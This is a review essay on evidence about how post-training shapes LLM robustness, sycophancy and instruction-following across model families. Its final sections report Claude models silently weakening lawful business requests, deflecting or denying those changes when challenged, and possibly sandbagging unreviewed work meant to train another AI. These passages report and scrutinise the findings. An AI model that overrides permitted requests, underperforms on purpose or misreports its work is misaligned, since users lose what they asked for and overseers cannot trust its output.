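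Shi and colleagues' results offer some hope that training on one kind of impossible request helps with others, since some of their altered problems contained conflicting conditions. But declining a mathematics problem is very different from telling a user that two formatting rules clash. A more direct approach would be to keep the instructions that the SEIF filter flags, use its explanations as references, and reward the model for naming the conflict, as Liang and colleagues do for missing information. The filter would first need to be more accurate, because at 80% agreement with people, it would flag some instructions that can be followed, and the model would learn to object to them.

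## What do differences between model families reveal about training?

Differences between model families rarely show which training choices caused them, because the developers made many different choices. Comparing versions of the same model reveals more about the effects of training. The broadest such comparison suggests that instruction tuning makes larger models harder to mislead but can make small ones much easier to mislead.

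### Why a gap does not identify a cause

Suppose a Qwen instruct model resists misleading prompts more often than a Llama instruct model. The difference could come from a better training objective, but the models also have different pretraining data, post-training examples and prompt formats, and they may differ in size.

A researcher could separate some of these causes by applying each developer's post-training to the other developer's base model. The table shows two sets of invented results for this experiment.

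| Base model | Post-training | Robustness if the base model matters more | Robustness if post-training matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen's | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen | Llama's | 75% | 65% |
| Llama | Qwen's | 65% | 75% |
| Llama | Llama's | 60% | 60% |

The finished models score 80% and 60% in both cases, so testing only those can't tell the two explanations apart.

Mu and colleagues came close to this design when they gave three base models the same SFT and DPO data. The models' scores on the handwritten system-prompt cases still differed widely, with Llama first and OLMo last. The base model evidently matters a lot, although the same training settings may also have suited some models better than others. Qwen scored higher than Llama on the distractor test, so even the order of the families depends on the task. We therefore can't attribute Qwen's larger losses under word bans to its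 tuning alone, and when Gemma and Mistral respond differently to the same SFT, we can't attribute the difference to a training objective.

Software can also create a gap between model families. Programs that connect one application to several developers' models translate each conversation into the format that a model accepts, and they can lose or change instructions in the process. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) reports that four such faults cut compliance from 30 out of 30 responses to none on both of the Gemini models tested. Raising a limit from 100 tokens to 1,124 made two Claude models exceed the original limit every time. Someone who didn't notice the change could easily conclude that Claude was bad at following length constraints.

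The size of a gap also depends on what researchers measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models' responses to the same open-ended questions. For each feature, such as the use of headings, they computed

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average difference between two models' responses to a prompt, $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average difference between responses from one model to that prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average difference between randomly paired responses. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself.

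The score was 0.91 for overall meaning but 0.24 for headings and about 0.1 for opening and closing phrases. A test that penalises headings or opening phrases is therefore likely to show larger differences between models than one that scores only content.

### What each kind of comparison can show

Researchers have four main ways to study the effect of training. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

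| Comparison | What stays the same | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models from different families | The test questions | Almost anything about how the developers built and served the models |
| A base model and its instruct version | Pretraining and size | All the post-training stages together, and often the prompt format |
| Checkpoints released after each stage | Pretraining, size and earlier stages | The new stage's data, objective and settings |
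| One base model trained with several objectives | The starting model and, ideally, the data and amount of training | Settings that suit one objective better than another |

Comparing a base model with its instruct version rules out differences in pretraining. If many families show the same change, tuning probably caused it, but the comparison doesn't show which part of tuning did.

Released checkpoints from successive training stages can narrow a difference in robustness down to one stage. The evidence is still observational, because the developer chose the stages to build a good model, not to isolate the effect of an objective. Moving from SFT to DPO changes the loss, but it also adds new prompts and rejected responses and usually changes the learning rate. The effect of DPO may also depend on the preceding SFT.

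Of the four approaches, training copies of one model with different objectives is the closest to a controlled experiment. But Mu et al. and Shuieh et al. each used very different learning rates for the methods they compared, so neither study isolated the effect of the objective. A convincing study would tune the settings for each objective separately, repeat the training with several random seeds, and try more than one base model.

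### Would a false hint change the answer?

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) compared base and instruct models in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2.

Each prompt asked a factual question and offered a true answer and a plausible false one. The researchers kept a question only if the model had answered it correctly at least once in 20 free attempts and preferred the true option when the prompt was neutral. They then added text that endorsed the false answer and checked whether the model switched to it, which they call a flip. The prompts had misleading content but no damaged wording.

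| Endorsement of the false answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| A user who is very sure | 47% |
| A random person | 46% |
| A bribe for choosing it | 33% |
| A majority of people | 21% |
| A user who is very unsure | 17% |

Five control prompts gave social information, such as that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer. They flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so the models were responding to the suggested answer, not just to the presence of an authority.

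### Initial preference and the size of the push

A model might resist a false hint because it strongly preferred the true answer to begin with or because the hint had little effect on it. De Marez and colleagues separate these using the model's preference for the truth,

$$S = \log P(\text{true answer}) - \log P(\text{false answer})$$

They call its value under the neutral prompt, $S_0$, the *truth margin*. If $S_t$ is the value after the hint, the *push* is $S_0 - S_t$. The model flips when the push is larger than the truth margin.

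Here are two invented models. The percentages assume that the two answers share all the probability.

| | Truth margin | Push | Preference after the hint | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | −1 | 88% → 27% |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 99% → 73% |

The hint pushes model B 1 unit further than model A, but only A flips. B's initial preference for its original answer was 3 units stronger than A's, so its final preference is still 2 units higher. Flip rates alone would make B look less sensitive to pressure.

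The instruct models in the study resembled model B. Their truth margins were typically 10.75 units larger than those of their base versions, while the hints typically pushed them 2.67 units further.

These raw figures partly reflect scale, because the instruct models' margins were spread almost four times as widely. Multiplying all of model A's preferences by four would give it a margin of 8 and a push of 12, but it would still flip on the same questions. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each model's figures by the standard deviation of its truth margins. On this scale, tuning raised the truth margin by 1.10 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on the push. Tuning mostly made models favour the true answer more strongly, without making them detectably less sensitive to pressure on the same scale.

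A related experiment also supports separating a model's initial preference from the effect of the prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, 2026) told Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was correct. On average, the hint raised that answer's log-odds by a roughly constant amount. An increase of 2, for example, raises a wrong answer's probability from 20% to 65%, but from 1% to only 7%. The same increase can therefore change an uncertain answer but leave a confident one intact. The shift persisted even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source.

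### Tuning helps large models more than small ones

Tuning lowered the average flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on questions where both versions preferred the truth without a hint. It helped most against a user's stated belief, where the rate fell by 9.1 points. It made almost no difference against bribery, so a benchmark built only on bribes would miss most of the benefit.

The results also differ greatly between model sizes, which the average does not show. De Marez and colleagues compared the two models in each pair by their worst flip rate, the rate under whichever endorsement misled the model most. The instruct version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B.

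Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning typically raised the worst flip rate by 42 percentage points in the models it hurt and lowered it by only 9 points in the models it helped. At 2 billion parameters and below, tuning typically increased the push even after the correction for scale. Small models also gained less truth margin from tuning, so they had less protection against a larger push.

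Larger instruct models flipped less often, while base models showed no clear trend with size. Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could therefore make an effect of size look like an effect of training. A regression on the worst flip rates explained only about 59% of the differences between models, so other influences matter too. Size and its interaction with tuning accounted for about 63% of the explained variation, more than either family or tuning alone in nearly all resampled datasets.

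The study is strong evidence that the effect of tuning varies with model size, but its paired analysis of the push used only 87 distinct questions. Models had to choose between two answers, so they couldn't correct the user or express doubt. Only the instruct models received their own chat format, so some of the difference between them and the base models could come from format. Testing both versions in both formats would show how much, and small models would be the most important to check.

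### What changes after each stage?

The instruct models in this study had completed all their developers' training stages, so the results don't show whether SFT, DPO or RLVR made the difference. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) examined the stages separately in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, but for a different behaviour. They gave models a question and a passage, and measured which kinds of passage the models relied on to answer.

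Wangsajaya and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The larger Llama had been post-trained with Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained the smaller one themselves, using the SFT and DPO data for OLMo 2 1B. This gave them models from two families with the same post-training data, which is rare.

SFT made all four models more likely to rely on a passage if it was short and fluent and shared words with the question. The researchers tracked this in the small Llama during training. Its accuracy on two of the three datasets stayed at roughly 80–90% while these preferences developed, so the preferences were not simply a by-product of getting better at the task.

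SFT made models favour fluent passages, so it might also make them more likely to ignore a document full of typos, even when the instruction is clean. The study didn't test this, but adding typos to the passages would be an easy test.

DPO largely removed the preferences that the smaller Llama model had learned during SFT, but it strengthened the larger one's preference for passages that share words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues trace this difference to the preference data. In the larger model's data, word overlap averaged 0.192 for preferred responses and 0.161 for rejected ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was smaller in the smaller model's data, where the averages were 0.158 and 0.150.

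The explanation is plausible and fits other evidence that DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the two responses in a pair. But the two Llama models also differ in size and pretraining, so the preference data may not be the only cause. Training copies of the same SFT checkpoint on each set of pairs would be a better test. The pattern was less consistent when the task was verifying claims rather than answering questions. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects.

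Qiu and colleagues found a similar order in two post-training pipelines. Each model's characteristic ways of responding emerged during SFT, and preference tuning then changed some of them. Most new patterns in formatting and the use of passages therefore seem to form during SFT.

How much a training stage affects robustness depends on the behaviour and on what the stage's training data contains, so SFT isn't the most important stage for every kind of robustness. DPO, for example, made OLMo 3.1 better than its SFT checkpoint at following an instruction that earlier answers contradicted.

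Researchers also need a measure that works equally well at every checkpoint. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used probes to predict from a model's internal activity which task a prompt had assigned to a particular name. In post-training, a probe fitted once and reused gave different results from one refitted at each checkpoint. If a reused probe becomes less accurate after DPO, the model may still contain the same information in a form that the old probe can't detect.

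A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information to answer correctly. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. It will always choose A, but you can tell the right answer from its score for B. Similarly, a model that ignores a fault in an instruction may still have detected it.

### Blocking the model's preferred words

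The August 2026 blocked-token test in *Decoding-Level Taboo* shows that differences between model families can depend on model size. The test blocks a model's preferred token whenever that token would start a new word. The table covers the school mathematics problems that each model normally solved and shows how many the model could still solve under the mildest blocking.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
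|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |

Tuning helped Gemma, Qwen and OLMo but not Llama. The researchers think the developers' post-training recipes caused this difference, since every family received the same kind of prompt and blocking, but acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the recipes from that of other differences they didn't measure.

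Tuning seems to help Llama at 70 billion parameters, though not at 8 billion, so it is doubtful that Llama's recipe simply fails to teach this skill. At 70 billion, the base model kept 36% of its normal accuracy and the instruct version kept 75%. These figures come from single runs on 100 problems and use a slightly different measure, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

In the Qwen family, tuning helped large models more than very small ones, as it did with false hints. At 0.5 billion parameters, the base and instruct versions both kept 6% of their correct answers. At 32 billion, the base model kept 59% and the instruct version 93%.

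The 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair may exaggerate the benefit of tuning, because its base model did unusually badly. It kept 8%, compared with 23% for the 3-billion-parameter base model and 52% for the 14-billion-parameter one. If it had scored between those two, tuning's 40-point advantage would have shrunk to 25 points or less. Choosing one size per family can distort a comparison between families, even when the sizes are similar.

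The researchers looked for a clue in how much each block forced a model to depart from its preferences. They measured this in bits as

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{preferred token})}{P(\text{replacement token})}$$

If the blocked token, which the model preferred, had a probability of 80% and its replacement 10%, the gap between them was 3 bits. Tuning widened the average gap in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, which suggests that it concentrated more probability on their preferred tokens. It didn't widen the gap in either Llama model, yet it helped the 70-billion-parameter one a lot. More concentrated probabilities therefore can't be necessary for the benefit, and their absence doesn't by itself explain why the other Llama gained nothing.

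When the 8-billion-parameter Llama failed, it often repeated phrases or never reached a final answer. Letting it write up to 1,024 tokens made no real difference, so a short output limit doesn't explain why tuning brought no benefit at this size. Researchers would need checkpoints from each stage of Llama's post-training, at both sizes, to find out which part matters.

### Silent changes in current commercial models

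Developers of commercial models rarely release such checkpoints, so outsiders mostly have to compare finished products. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) compared 15 commercial and open models on 145 clear, lawful requests from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. AlShikh measured how often a model weakened or altered the request without telling the user.

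| Model | Requests silently overridden |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Both Claude models, pooled | 36.2% |
| The other 13 models, pooled | 5.8% |

The gap between Opus and Fable is far too large to be chance, and missing results don't explain it. The rates in the table count missing results in the total. Excluding them raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which implies that about 11 results were missing for Opus and 25 for Fable.

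The pooled rate depends on the mix of requests. The Claude models overrode 65% to 71% of requests in law, human resources, healthcare operations and financial management. If each of the 12 areas had about the same number of prompts, those four would account for roughly 65 of the 105 Claude overrides, and the rate in the other eight would be about 21%. A company that mostly asks for software documentation might see a much lower rate than a law firm.

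AlShikh has a commercial interest in the result. The company Writer lists AlShikh as its co-founder and chief technology officer, and it competes with Anthropic and other developers in the study by selling language models and agents to businesses. The findings may still be correct, but replication by someone without that interest would be especially valuable.

### What counts as an override?

By AlShikh's standard, a model should either write what the user requested or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. Changing a 60-day payment term to 30 days without mentioning it would be an obvious violation. Other cases depend on judgement. If a user asks for a strict attendance policy and the model adds "except where the law requires otherwise", readers might disagree about whether the model overrode the request or drafted the policy competently.

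The study's abstract does not specify whether people or a model made these judgements, or how often independent judges agreed. These details matter because a judge who counts every added legal exception as an override would penalise cautious models most in areas such as law and healthcare, where the Claude models had their highest rates. A good check would have lawyers and other specialists judge the drafts without knowing which model wrote them, and have them separate harmless additions from changes that defeat the user's purpose.

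AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides over four turns of conversation. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0%. These admissions are weak evidence about why the changes occurred. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. The experiments with false hints also give a reason for caution, because a very confident user often made models abandon answers they had preferred. Challenging Claude about drafts that contained no override would show how often it confesses to something it didn't do.

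### Why the cause remains unknown

Even if independent judges confirm the gap, the study can't show which part of Claude's development caused it. The cause might be preference data that rewarded cautious drafts, training that encouraged Claude to protect people affected by a request, or examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Outsiders can't distinguish these explanations without the data and checkpoints. Two models from the same developer also aren't independent tests of a training method.

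The cause may lie outside ordinary training. Breunig quotes Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which described hidden safeguards that could modify prompts or adjust the model's internal activity during use. Anthropic retreated from this approach after criticism. Those safeguards concerned AI research, not business documents, so they don't explain AlShikh's results, but they show that a commercial service can change a model's behaviour in ways users can't see.

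Suspicions about intent are even harder to test. 观察者网's *Claude正暗中搞砸用户的工作？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers complaints that Claude was deliberately spoiling users' research and coding work. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to do this and said that Claude sometimes makes mistakes.

The report also describes an experiment that kept the model constant and changed only the context. Claude Opus 5.5 had to optimise code for graphics chips, and in some sessions the prompt said the code would help train another AI model and nobody would review it. At first, the success rate was 25% lower in those sessions. In a larger follow-up, the drop in quality was only 7% and was not statistically reliable. This design tests whether a particular context changes Claude's work better than a comparison between families does, but neither establishes the role of training.

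Rankings of commercial models also change with the type of instruction. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested AI agents under five *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions. Three GPT models were among the four most compliant overall, but different models broke different kinds of instruction. GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of instructions about when to ask for clarification and when to proceed without it. In a separate set of tasks that required information only the user had, 29.5% of all attempts ended without a reply from the user, usually because the agent had not asked.

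Anthropic could investigate the silent overrides by running AlShikh's prompts on Claude's checkpoints after each training stage, with any additional safeguards switched off. If the overrides first appeared after preference tuning, Anthropic could retrain that stage without the pairs that favour cautious drafts and see whether the overrides disappeared.
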